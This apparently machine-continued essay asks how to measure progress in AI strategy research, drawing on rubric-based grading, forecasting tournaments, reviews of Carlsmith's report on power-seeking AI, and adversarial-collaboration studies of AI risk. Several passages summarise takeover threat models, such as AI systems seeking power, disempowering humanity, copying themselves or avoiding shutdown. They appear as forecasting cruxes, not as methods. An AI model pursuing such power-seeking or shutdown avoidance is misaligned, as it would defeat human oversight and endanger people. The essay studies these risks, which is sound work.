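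If recognising a discovery always took five years, a list made in 2020 would contain nothing discovered after 2015, however much people had discovered since. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking about 2015–2020 again in 2030 and comparing the answers with those given in 2020 about 2005–2010. Both periods would then be judged ten years after they ended.

The number of insights found also depends on who counts them. A reader of *Essays on Longtermism*, an academic collection from 2025, searched it for new ideas that should change what a large funder does, and found surprisingly few. The reader suspected that ideas were getting harder to find, but thought it more likely that such books exist to make the subject academically respectable. The reader's list of past insights that were good enough included patient philanthropy and cluelessness, the problem that nobody can foresee most of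 the effects of an action. In 2020, Daniel had judged that neither idea was new.

In December 2025 another forum user asked why longtermists had still not produced a promising intervention. It had to be well supported, practical, new since philosophers coined the word "longtermism" in 2017, and not worth doing for the sake of people alive today. The user found none, but the date requirement alone rules out efforts to prevent human extinction, which people had proposed long before 2017. Other users replied that longtermism could be important without suggesting anything new if it changed which existing options people thought best.

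This is a good reply, and it also applies to crucial considerations. By Bostrom's definition, they matter when people take them into account, which may be long after someone first thinks of them.

### Candidates since 2020

Katja Grace's 2022 argument for trying to slow AI down counts as a consideration that overturns a strategy for anyone who had dismissed the idea, although someone could have made most of the argument years earlier.

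Dario Amodei argues that a slowdown is much more useful now than it would have been in 2023, which is a large change for a campaigner deciding when to push for one. The idea that timing matters is fairly old. The new part is that models have become good enough to be worth studying.

AI may also soon be better than people at strategy research. A funder who expects this should pay for answers that people will need before then, such as how to treat AI systems that might be conscious, and leave puzzles about infinite universes until later. That would overturn the plans of a funder who mainly supports abstract theory. The idea is simple enough that somebody probably had it before 2020, but it mattered less to people who expected advanced AI in 2050.

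The fast progress in algorithms that Cotra's model missed is harder to classify, because whether a fact is crucial depends on the plan. A foundation that makes one-year grants could just adjust to an earlier date for human-level AI, but the same change could ruin a plan to train researchers over three decades.

In three of these four cases, the new part is mostly a fact about AI rather than an argument.

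### What the rate of discovery would mean

If better records showed that people are finding fewer crucial considerations than before, that might reflect well on the early researchers, Stefan Schubert suggested in reply to Daniel, because they were good enough to find most of the important ones quickly. Daniel still thought that finding fewer than expected was a reason to lower one's opinion of the research slightly, but he was unsure how many to expect. Another user pointed out that people in this field probably had less training and experience than researchers in most academic fields. If so, they may have missed considerations that others could find.

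Researchers could test these explanations by asking capable people to think about AI strategy without reading the existing work. If Schubert is right, they should mostly rediscover what others have found. If the field has stalled, some should come up with something new and important fairly soon.

A different explanation is that the new considerations are mostly empirical. If so, discoveries should tend to follow experiments and events, and essays about general principles should seldom change anyone's plans. The candidates since 2020 fit this explanation best. But four examples are weak evidence, and people are more likely to remember an argument that recent events have made vivid.

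The discovery rate also depends on how many people are looking. The number of people in non-technical AI safety work grew about fivefold between 2022 and 2025. If they find as many crucial considerations each year as before, each person is finding only about a fifth as many.

A steady rate would also have two sides. The search would still be paying off, but today's conclusions would probably not last. If people overturn a strategy once every five years on average, at random times, the chance that the present one survives ten years is:

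e^(−10/5) ≈ 14%

If strategic advice has often been overturned in the past, current advice may be overturned too. This is the pessimistic induction, applied to advice instead of theories. It is less worrying if each new consideration changes the estimated value of a policy less than the one before. Suppose successive arguments move the estimate from 10 to −6, then to 2, then to −1. The sign has changed three times, but the estimate is settling near zero, and people are learning that the policy doesn't matter much either way. Estimates of 10, −8, 9 and −10 also change sign three times, but they aren't settling, so the last one shouldn't be trusted. Researchers should therefore record how much each consideration changed people's estimates, as well as how many considerations there were.

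### Whether later people will know better

In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people in the future will probably be able to do more good with the same resources than we can, because they will know more. He asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 should have spent money trying to improve the long-run future directly or left it to us. We would clearly prefer to have the money, because that person believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw, and thought that women and people of other races and religions mattered less than Christian men.

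The comparison is less clear for 1920 or 1970, but MacAskill thinks it leads to the same conclusion. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began to study seriously how to value future populations only after 1984. AI researchers learned how well deep learning works only in the decade or so before he wrote, so they could not have known earlier what kind of safety research it would need. He expects knowledge to keep growing and lists many gaps that later people might fill, such as how AI will develop, how likely civilisation is to recover from a disaster, and how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

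If MacAskill is right, strategic judgement should keep improving. But many of his examples are scientific discoveries, which help careless thinkers as well as careful ones, so his argument is a stronger reason to expect more evidence than to expect better reasoning.

He illustrates the value of waiting with a decision that somebody today has a 60% chance of getting right and somebody later has an 80% chance of getting right. It is worth giving up as much as 0.2 of the value of a right decision to let the later person choose. For AI, waiting has another cost, because the choice may no longer be open. If there is a 25% chance that somebody else has settled the matter by then, the later person's advantage disappears:

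0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6

Anyone who thinks the decisive choices about AI may come within a few years should therefore often act on today's judgement, even if they are sure later judgement would be better. MacAskill also accepts that nobody should wait forever, because learning will slow and every delay leaves less of the future to influence.

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) doubts that the history supports waiting. He argues that MacAskill mostly compares earlier times with the present and says little to show that people in 1920, for instance, were better placed than people in 1600, which hardly establishes a trend. Mogensen's deeper objection is that someone deciding whether to spend or invest needs to know which does more good, not whether spending does more good than it used to.

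Suppose that £1 million spent directly did one unit of good in 1920, two in 1970 and four today, and that investing the same sum did just as much good at each date. The value of spending would have quadrupled, but that would be no reason to prefer investing. MacAskill's history would look just as impressive. Mogensen's objection is therefore a strong one against the advice to wait, but it doesn't affect the simpler claim that people's knowledge has grown and will probably keep growing.

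### Possibilities nobody has thought of

People will later discover some possibilities that nobody has imagined yet. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that such possibilities undermine attempts to work out which strategy does the most good overall. The usual method is to list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. People can't do this for outcomes they haven't thought of, and he doesn't think they can trust their intuition to allow for them correctly. He concludes that they should suspend judgement about which strategies are better.

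Suppose a donor is considering a grant to a campaign to slow AI down. The consequences she can think of add up to 10 units of good. If those she can't think of might add anything from −50 to 50, the total could be between −40 and 60. Discovering another benefit worth 2 units would change this to between −38 and 62, so she still couldn't say whether the grant is better than nothing.

She can't assume that the unknown consequences cancel out, because she has some reasons to expect them to be good and others to expect them to be bad. New policies often do harm that nobody foresaw, which counts against the grant. But people may notice possible harms from acting more readily than possible harms from doing nothing, which would make the known consequences look worse than they should. It would be a remarkable coincidence if such reasons balanced exactly.

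The weak point of DiGiovanni's argument is that it depends on the unknown consequences being large compared with the known ones, and nobody has a good way to measure them. If the unknown consequences could add only between −5 and 5 units, the grant would be worth at least five and could go ahead. They are probably very large for someone who wants to maximise well-being over billions of years. They are probably much smaller for someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years, although the nanotechnology ladder shows that even a goal like this can lead to seven different arguments.

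*Cluelessness*, a summary of the debate, suggests looking for cautious options that can be justified without arbitrary guesses about the unknown, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer. But waiting also has unknown consequences, and MacAskill's critics and supporters would disagree about whether it helps.

If DiGiovanni is right, unawareness is itself a crucial consideration. It would be a larger one than any of the four candidates since 2020, because it would overturn almost every conclusion impartial altruists have reached about where to direct effort. Bostrom's lecture included the basic worry, but *Cluelessness* notes that the older work didn't develop its implications rigorously.

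### Estimating how many are still missing

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake without seeing all of them. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If two-thirds of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about two-thirds of all the fish. Researchers could try this method, called capture-recapture, on ideas.

Suppose two people independently list the crucial considerations they know about AI. One lists 20 and the other lists 15, and ten are on both lists. The first person has thought of ten of the other's 15, or two-thirds, so the first list probably contains about two-thirds of all there are:

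estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different considerations, so about five are still missing. With lists this short, chance alone makes the estimate very uncertain. The number missing could easily be anything from none to about 11.

The answer also depends on when two considerations count as the same. If one person writes "companies will race each other" and another writes "countries will race each other", somebody has to decide whether to count one consideration or two.

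| Items in common | Estimated total | On at least one list | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.5 | 27 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 12 | 25 | 23 | 2 |

A bigger problem is that the two people have probably read the same things, which makes their lists overlap more than they should and the estimate come out too low. Suppose there are 60 crucial considerations, of which 30 are in well-known books and 30 are not in any book. If both people take their lists at random from the books, one choosing 20 and the other 15, they will have about ten in common. The calculation will then give a total of 30, with five missing from both lists, when 35 are actually missing.

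Specialisation can cause the opposite error. The lists of an economist and a computer security expert might share only three items because each person knows a different part of the subject. The formula would then give a total of 100, even if the true number is far lower. Researchers could compare several pairs of people, some with similar backgrounds and some with very different ones, to estimate roughly how much the result depends on differences in background. The lists that people have posted on the EA Forum are of little use for this comparison, because the people who wrote them have read many of the same posts.

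Even a correct count wouldn't show how safe the present strategy is, since one missing consideration may matter more than all the others. In the nanotechnology ladder, someone who knows six of the seven steps has found 86% of them but still opposes funding. She would have reason to stop if she knew the seventh.

The effect of the missing considerations depends on how likely each one is to reverse the conclusion. Two reversals cancel out, so the conclusion stands if the number of reversals is even. If n considerations are missing and each independently has a chance f of reversing the conclusion, then:

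chance that the conclusion stands = (1 + (1 − 2f)ⁿ) / 2

If five considerations are missing and each has a 2% chance of reversing the conclusion, the conclusion has a 91% chance of standing. If each has a 20% chance, this falls to 54%, even though people have already found 25 of the 30 considerations. Finding three of the missing five without any reversal would raise it only to 68%. Researchers would therefore learn more by checking how often past considerations reversed a conclusion than by making the count more precise.

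## Grading the reasoning instead of the outcome

An analysis can be well argued even if it misses a crucial consideration or events prove it wrong. Readers could therefore grade strategic analyses from 2014 and 2026 on the quality of their reasoning, without waiting to see who was right. Nobody seems to have done this for AI strategy, but researchers have tested similar ratings on intelligence reports and on philosophical arguments.

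### How a fair comparison would work

Researchers would collect, say, 100 analyses from each period. They would need to choose them by a rule that ignores fame, because the papers from 2014 that people still remember are probably among the best of their time. They would remove names, dates and mentions of later events, and shuffle the documents. Several raters would independently score each document using a rubric, a fixed list of criteria for awarding marks. The raters would also guess the year each document was written, to test whether the editing had hidden it.

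Hiding an analysis's date from raters often wouldn't prevent hindsight bias, because they could recognise the period from the content. An analysis from 2014 might discuss copying human brains into computers, while one from 2026 will probably discuss language models. Researchers could delete such passages, but an argument about the pace of AI makes little sense without its evidence.

To mark an argument fairly, raters also need to know roughly when it was written, which is what the researchers are trying to hide. Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden takeoff was fairly new to most readers in 2008, but anyone who repeated it today without mentioning the objections would deserve a lower mark. The researchers could hide only the authors' names and attach a page on what people knew and had argued at the time.

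### Studies of intelligence analysis

American intelligence agencies already grade reasoning. After they failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and misjudged Iraq's weapons, Congress demanded common standards for their reports. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, covers how analysts write reports and how others evaluate them. Among other things, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives.

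*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether raters agree when they apply these standards. The 15 raters had done postgraduate study in the humanities and had marked essays before. They trained for two hours by marking sample reports and discussing their differences, then independently marked 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The table gives the reliability of their average marks, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

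| Raters per report | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

By convention, reliability below 0.4 is poor and reliability above 0.75 is excellent. Averaging raters' scores helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. Removing a bad criterion can help almost as much as adding raters. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped the criterion about charts and other visual information, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76.

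Training probably helps too, but the evidence is weaker. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, found a reliability of 0.29 for groups of three untrained students, and 0.61 for other students who had first practised together for 45 minutes. The second figure comes from only ten reports, and its margin of error runs from below zero to 0.89. The researchers had also chosen reports that caused unusual disagreement the first time, so agreement would probably have risen anyway. Students who practised together then marked the same report, so they may have agreed because they had settled on the same reading of the rubric.

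Reliability also depends on how researchers combine the marks. When they gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to communication, the untrained students' reliability fell from 0.29 to zero. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, asks whether raters should calculate an overall score at all. Anyone comparing old and new analyses of AI should at least fix the weights beforehand.

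Random disagreement between raters wouldn't ruin such a comparison, but it would make it more expensive. If the quality of reasoning had improved by half a standard deviation, then to have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need roughly:

documents per period = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.5² × reliability)

That is 63 documents if the ratings are free of error, 103 with three raters and 171 with one. Even 103 could be hard to find for 2014, when only a few dozen people worked on the subject. Adding documents or raters doesn't correct a mistake that all the raters make, such as preferring a certain style.

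### Whether better marks mean better judgement

Marcoci and colleagues say the American standards rest on three assumptions: that raters can apply them consistently, that they capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. The two studies are mostly about consistency. The 2018 study also compared the untrained students' marks with those of people who knew the problems well and had long experience of assessing arguments, and the correlation was only 0.29.

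Neither study tested whether reports with higher marks were more accurate, and the 2018 study found little earlier evidence on the question. The rubric has a criterion called "makes accurate judgments and assessments", but raters score it by whether a judgement is clear and unconditional. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers have said the agencies are making a huge bet that following the standards leads to accuracy.

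Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the development of the standards, has said that data on thousands of reports show "we're getting better". Ratings of AI strategy would provide the same kind of evidence. But analysts learn the standards in training and know that evaluators will apply them, so they may have become better at meeting the standards without becoming better at judging the world.

Researchers could test whether better reasoning about AI goes with more accurate forecasts by grading forecasters' explanations before anyone knows the results. If forecasts with higher-graded explanations later had better Brier scores, grades for reasoning would deserve more trust, at least on short-run questions.

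### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

The closest thing to such grading in AI strategy is a set of reviews of one long report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022). The report splits the risk into six steps and gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones. Open Philanthropy, where Joseph Carlsmith worked, asked experts to review his draft in 2021 and later paid for 21 superforecasters to do the same. The table shows his original estimates, those of two reviewers who disagreed strongly, and the superforecasters' medians.

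| Step, by 2070 | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 30% | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 15% | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 65% | 90% | 25% |
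| Humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 30% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **0.4%** | **5%** | **44%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate given** | **0.4%** | **5%** | **65%** | **1%** |

The 12 public expert reviews of Carlsmith's report that included numbers gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The highest came from Nate Soares of MIRI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned", but its estimate "much too low". He would presumably have graded the reasoning highly, though his own estimate was about 15 times as high as the report's. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10%, but his argument was much the same, so a rater would have had little reason to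 change the grade.

The reviewers disagreed about safety as well as dates. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought people could correct dangerous systems fairly easily, with help from other AI systems. Kokotajlo and Soares doubted that society would respond competently to warnings. The philosopher David Wallace suspected that people would need to understand an AI's goals to build such a capable system, which would make safety less of a separate problem.

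Splitting the argument into six steps also affected the answers. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Ben Garfinkel writes that he was a little surprised his figures came to only 0.4%, and would have predicted a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo thought the risk was higher than his own figures implied. Both were aware of the worry that splitting a claim into many steps tends to produce too low a number. If the right probability for each of six steps is 90%, the overall probability should be 53%, but someone who cautiously says 80% each time will get 26%.

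*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* notes that multiplying the superforecasters' median estimates for the steps gives a different probability from their overall estimate. This doesn't show that any of them was inconsistent, because the product of the medians doesn't generally equal the median of the individual forecasters' products.

The reviewers knew who had written the report and used no rubric for its quality, so their reviews can't show whether it was better reasoned than earlier work.

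### Ratings of single arguments

Raters may agree more easily about one argument than about a whole report. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains short texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and politics, and critiques of them. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven things: how central its target is to the text, how strongly it counts against that target, how correct it is, how clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant, whether it sticks to one issue, and how good it is overall. They don't see who wrote the critique or how others have rated it.

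One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the statement about her belief already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because reporting someone's moral belief isn't making a moral claim. Another critique was that calling all her beliefs true is a moral claim, since some of them are about what people ought to do. It scored 0.95, 1 and 1.

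In a test, four people rated all 52 critiques and two others rated some. The raters' first scores were typically 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average. After seven or eight hours of meetings, the difference fell to 0.06 to 0.07, and only three large disagreements remained. Raters had instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was right.

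This is encouraging for anyone who wants to grade strategic reasoning without first settling whether the strategy was right. But the raters mostly belonged to one small team, and they often disagreed about what a text meant or how much background knowledge to assume. Both kinds of disagreement would be worse with old documents. The method is also slow. Carlsmith's report alone is 57 pages long, and raters would have to pick out its main arguments, score each one and decide how to combine the scores.

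### Language models as raters

Language models could do this much faster. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection had grown to 1,461 arguments by August 2026. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal rater would probably score only about 85. The best model still scores well below that, but at the current pace models may start to approach it in about a year.

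A model could apply the same rubric to thousands of old and new analyses. But it could match these experts' ratings and still be wrong. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model that scores well has partly learned her standards.

Models can also mistake good writing for good reasoning. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an untrained model scored critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. It gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by language models, but to only 10% of those written by people. It may have been responding to the language models' fluent, confident style. Another possibility is that the critiques were unusually deceptive, because the researchers had used other models to help select them.

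After training on expert ratings, the model gave none of these critiques such a high score, and it kept most of its improvement when the researchers reworded the texts. This matters for comparing periods because many writers in 2026 polish their work with language models, which writers in 2014 couldn't do. Researchers could reduce the advantage this gives recent writers by having a model rewrite all the documents in the same style, then checking that it hadn't repaired any arguments.

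The index includes a way to grade reasoning that doesn't depend on anyone's taste, which is to check whether a model's answers contradict each other. For example, a model might give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Researchers could check strategists' published probabilities in the same way. Fewer contradictions would mean their reasoning had improved, though consistent beliefs can still be false.

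### Longer, more explicit and more cautious writing

Suppose two advisers recommend the same policy for the same reason. One explains it in two pages. The other adds ten pages on her sources, four alternatives and the probability of each, none of which affects her advice. The second adviser would probably get the higher mark under the American standards, although their judgement is the same. Raters in the study by Marcoci and colleagues complained about this kind of "box-ticking". One said the rubric rewarded "just putting headings and separating information", and another said a report could score very well without answering the question.

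Cautious wording can raise marks too. "AI could automate most programming by 2028" is much harder to fault than "AI will automate most programming by 2028", but it gives a government less to plan with. Stating a probability of 70% would be cautious and still useful. Raters can also accidentally penalise reports for explaining their reasoning. One rater in the same study noticed that a report with an unexplained probability was marked "fair", while a report that gave a faulty explanation lost marks.

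If AI strategists have learned since 2014 to add summaries, probabilities and lists of objections, their marks could rise even if their decisions have not improved. Researchers could compare documents of similar length and deduct marks for irrelevant material, as Cooper and colleagues do. They could also ask raters to judge only the main argument.

Explicit reasoning is still useful because it makes errors easier to find. Critics could identify the faulty growth rate in Cotra's model because she had written it down. If she had published only "around 2050", her forecast would have been no better, and nobody could have said which assumption to change. Carlsmith's six steps help in the same way. When the steps are multiplied together, Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's totals differ by a factor of about 108, but their estimates for any single step differ by no more than a factor of five. They disagree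 most about whether safe systems are much harder to build, so that would be a good question for them to debate first.

Researchers could test whether explicit reasoning is easier to check by planting the same error in a short analysis and in a longer, more explicit version, then giving each to different readers. If more readers found the error in the longer version, some of the marks it gained from its extra length would be deserved.

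## Experiments on whether effort improves judgement

Experienced strategists may judge AI better than newcomers because they were better judges from the start, not because of the effort they have put in. Experimenters can rule this out by deciding at random who makes the effort.

Suppose 400 people volunteer to forecast AI policy, and a computer randomly picks 200 of them to take a course first. The other 200 are the control group. The two groups will be about equally clever, keen and well informed, and if they answer the same questions on the same days, the same news will be available to both. If the people who took the course then do better by more than luck would explain, the course is almost certainly the reason. A trial like this can show that a certain kind of effort improves judgement, but not that such effort caused any improvement that has already happened.

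### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project ran experiments of this kind inside the American intelligence tournament that produced the first superforecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, when volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree forecast 199 events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 2012.

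In the first year the researchers randomly divided 1,593 people into nine groups, one for each combination of three training options and three ways of working. People had either no training, about 45 minutes of training in imagining different futures, or about 45 minutes of training in probability. The probability course taught them to look for similar past cases, average estimates from several sources, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see what others had forecast, and some discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25.

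Both courses made forecasts more accurate, and the probability course helped more. People who could see others' forecasts did better than people who couldn't, and teams did better still.

The second-year experiment compared probability training with no training, and working in teams with working alone. The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues add the errors on "yes" and "no", so scores on yes-or-no questions are double those from the formula used earlier, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

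| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone, untrained** | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| **Alone, trained** | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| **Team, untrained** | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| **Team, trained** | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| **Superforecasters** | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the error by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. Training helped less consistently than teamwork. Trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week and no better in the last.

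Mellers and colleagues were impressed that 45 minutes of training helped over two periods of eight to ten months each. But participants could go back to the material at any time, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect of a single session would last. Teams also had extra lessons in criticising each other constructively, which may account for some of the gain attributed to teamwork.

Good forecasting methods sometimes give worse results on a particular question. One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on how often such clashes had happened, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. Then a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on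 this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

### Putting the best forecasters together

The superforecasters have the best scores in the table, but they are the weakest evidence about the effect of effort because they were not chosen at random. The researchers took the 60 best performers of the first year and put them into five teams of 12.

Some of the 60 must have owed their first-year scores partly to luck, so they should have done somewhat worse in the second year. They didn't, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that elite teams avoided this decline two years in a row. Working with other excellent forecasters may have prevented it, but members of elite teams also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and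 answering 95 questions, compared with 61.

The researchers could have separated these explanations by randomly assigning half of the best 120 forecasters to elite teams and the other half to ordinary ones. They did not, so the superforecasters' lead over trained teams combines the effects of ability, effort and working with other strong forecasters.

### Bias, information and noise

People can forecast better because they know more, because they have stopped repeating the same mistake, or because their forecasts have become less erratic. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model to separate these causes and applies it to the Good Judgment Project.

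They explain the idea with two tosses of a fair coin, where forecasters again estimate the chance that both are heads. The Brier scores below follow from their example and use the simpler formula.

| What the forecaster does | Forecasts | Average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows neither toss | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Knows the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Knows the first toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 30% | 0.130 |
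| Knows one toss and mistakes an unrelated toss for the other | 0% or 100% | 25% | 0.250 |

Information makes the second forecaster better than the first. The third has the same information but is biased, because her forecasts are too high on average. The fourth also has the same information, and her forecasts are right on average, but they vary with a toss unrelated to the outcome. This noise doubles her error, and she would have done better knowing nothing.

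For real events, the model imagines that all the relevant signals add up to a hidden number, and that the event happens if this number is positive. Each forecaster has her own reading of the number, based on the signals she has noticed. The three components are:

bias = average reading − average hidden number

information = covariance of the reading and the hidden number

noise = variance of the reading − information

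Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Variation in a forecaster's readings counts as information if it covaries with the truth, and as noise otherwise.

For example, Satopää and colleagues estimated these components for a trained group and an untrained one from both groups' forecasts of the same events, 30 days before the answers were known. They then swapped the trained group's values into the untrained group's one at a time and calculated how much each swap improved the expected Brier score. As with reasoning and evidence, the result depends on which component changes first, so they averaged over all six possible orders. In the invented example of strategists in 2018 and 2026, 0.025 of the improvement would come from reasoning and 0.095 from evidence by the same method.

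Training, teamwork and putting top performers together improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise. This is surprising for training, which was partly meant to reduce bias. Forecasters tended to expect too much change, and training hardly affected this. Among people working alone, the estimated bias was 0.46 without training and 0.45 with it. With a bias of that size, someone with no information and no noise would give a typical change a 33% chance, when only about 19% of such changes happened.

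Teams were somewhat less biased than people working alone. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the study, adds that teamwork greatly reduced noise, improved information shortly before an event, and reduced bias when the event was further away. The estimated bias was 0.22 for trained teams and −0.09 for superforecasters, who may have expected slightly too little change.

So most of the benefit came from more consistent forecasts rather than from understanding world politics better. That is still an improvement in judgement, but averaging people's forecasts is an easier way to get some of it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

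The split might be quite different for AI. The tournament's questions ranged from bond yields to Ebola, and a mistake counts as bias only if it goes in the same direction across questions, so someone who overestimates change in Serbia and underestimates it in Syria looks noisy. Questions about AI have much more in common. The people who underestimated one test result in 2022 mostly underestimated the others too, and making their forecasts more consistent wouldn't have corrected that.

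### Months of argument about AI risk

Nobody seems to have run a similar trial of training, discussion or help from AI systems with questions about AI, even in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from two studies in which people argued about AI at length, but neither had a control group.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants an incentive to write persuasive arguments as well as to forecast accurately, but months of debate hardly changed the superforecasters' or the experts' estimates of extinction risk. The median superforecaster put the probability of an AI catastrophe of any kind at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%.

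Critics had several explanations. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them while debating a dozen other subjects. One participant thought people commented less as the tournament went on. Another admitted he had forgotten that some smart people thought AI was mostly hype, so he was unprepared to argue with them.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and explained their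 reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved them.

The participants spent eight weeks on a single question, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or almost no economy. The participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

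| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concerned** | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| **Sceptics** | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even these small changes mostly didn't come from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that after GPT-4 came out, governments and the public took AI more seriously than they had expected. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth now thought AI more likely to take power without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason. The study had no control group of equally worried people who didn't take part, so it couldn't measure how much the news alone lowered such estimates.

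The study couldn't measure whether anyone's judgement improved, because nobody knows the true risk. But 20% and 0.12% can't both be good estimates, so at least one group was far off before the study and was still far off after weeks of well-organised argument.

Researchers in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group had learned when their theory applied and when their opponent's did.

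### Why the two sides still disagreed

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem in the AI study. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. For example, the concerned participants knew the sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard and would require many unlikely things to go wrong first. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper understanding might take longer.

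Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Most of those they tested would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each side, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

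Arithmetic partly explains this. A rational forecaster can't expect her estimate to rise on average, so if she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can give herself at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. She must think it even less likely that the answer to any question, however good, will bring her close to 20%.

The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants would learn most from progress on making AI safe, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from seeing AI systems do harm in pursuit of power. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. Debating the evidence that would persuade one side might therefore not change the other side's views.

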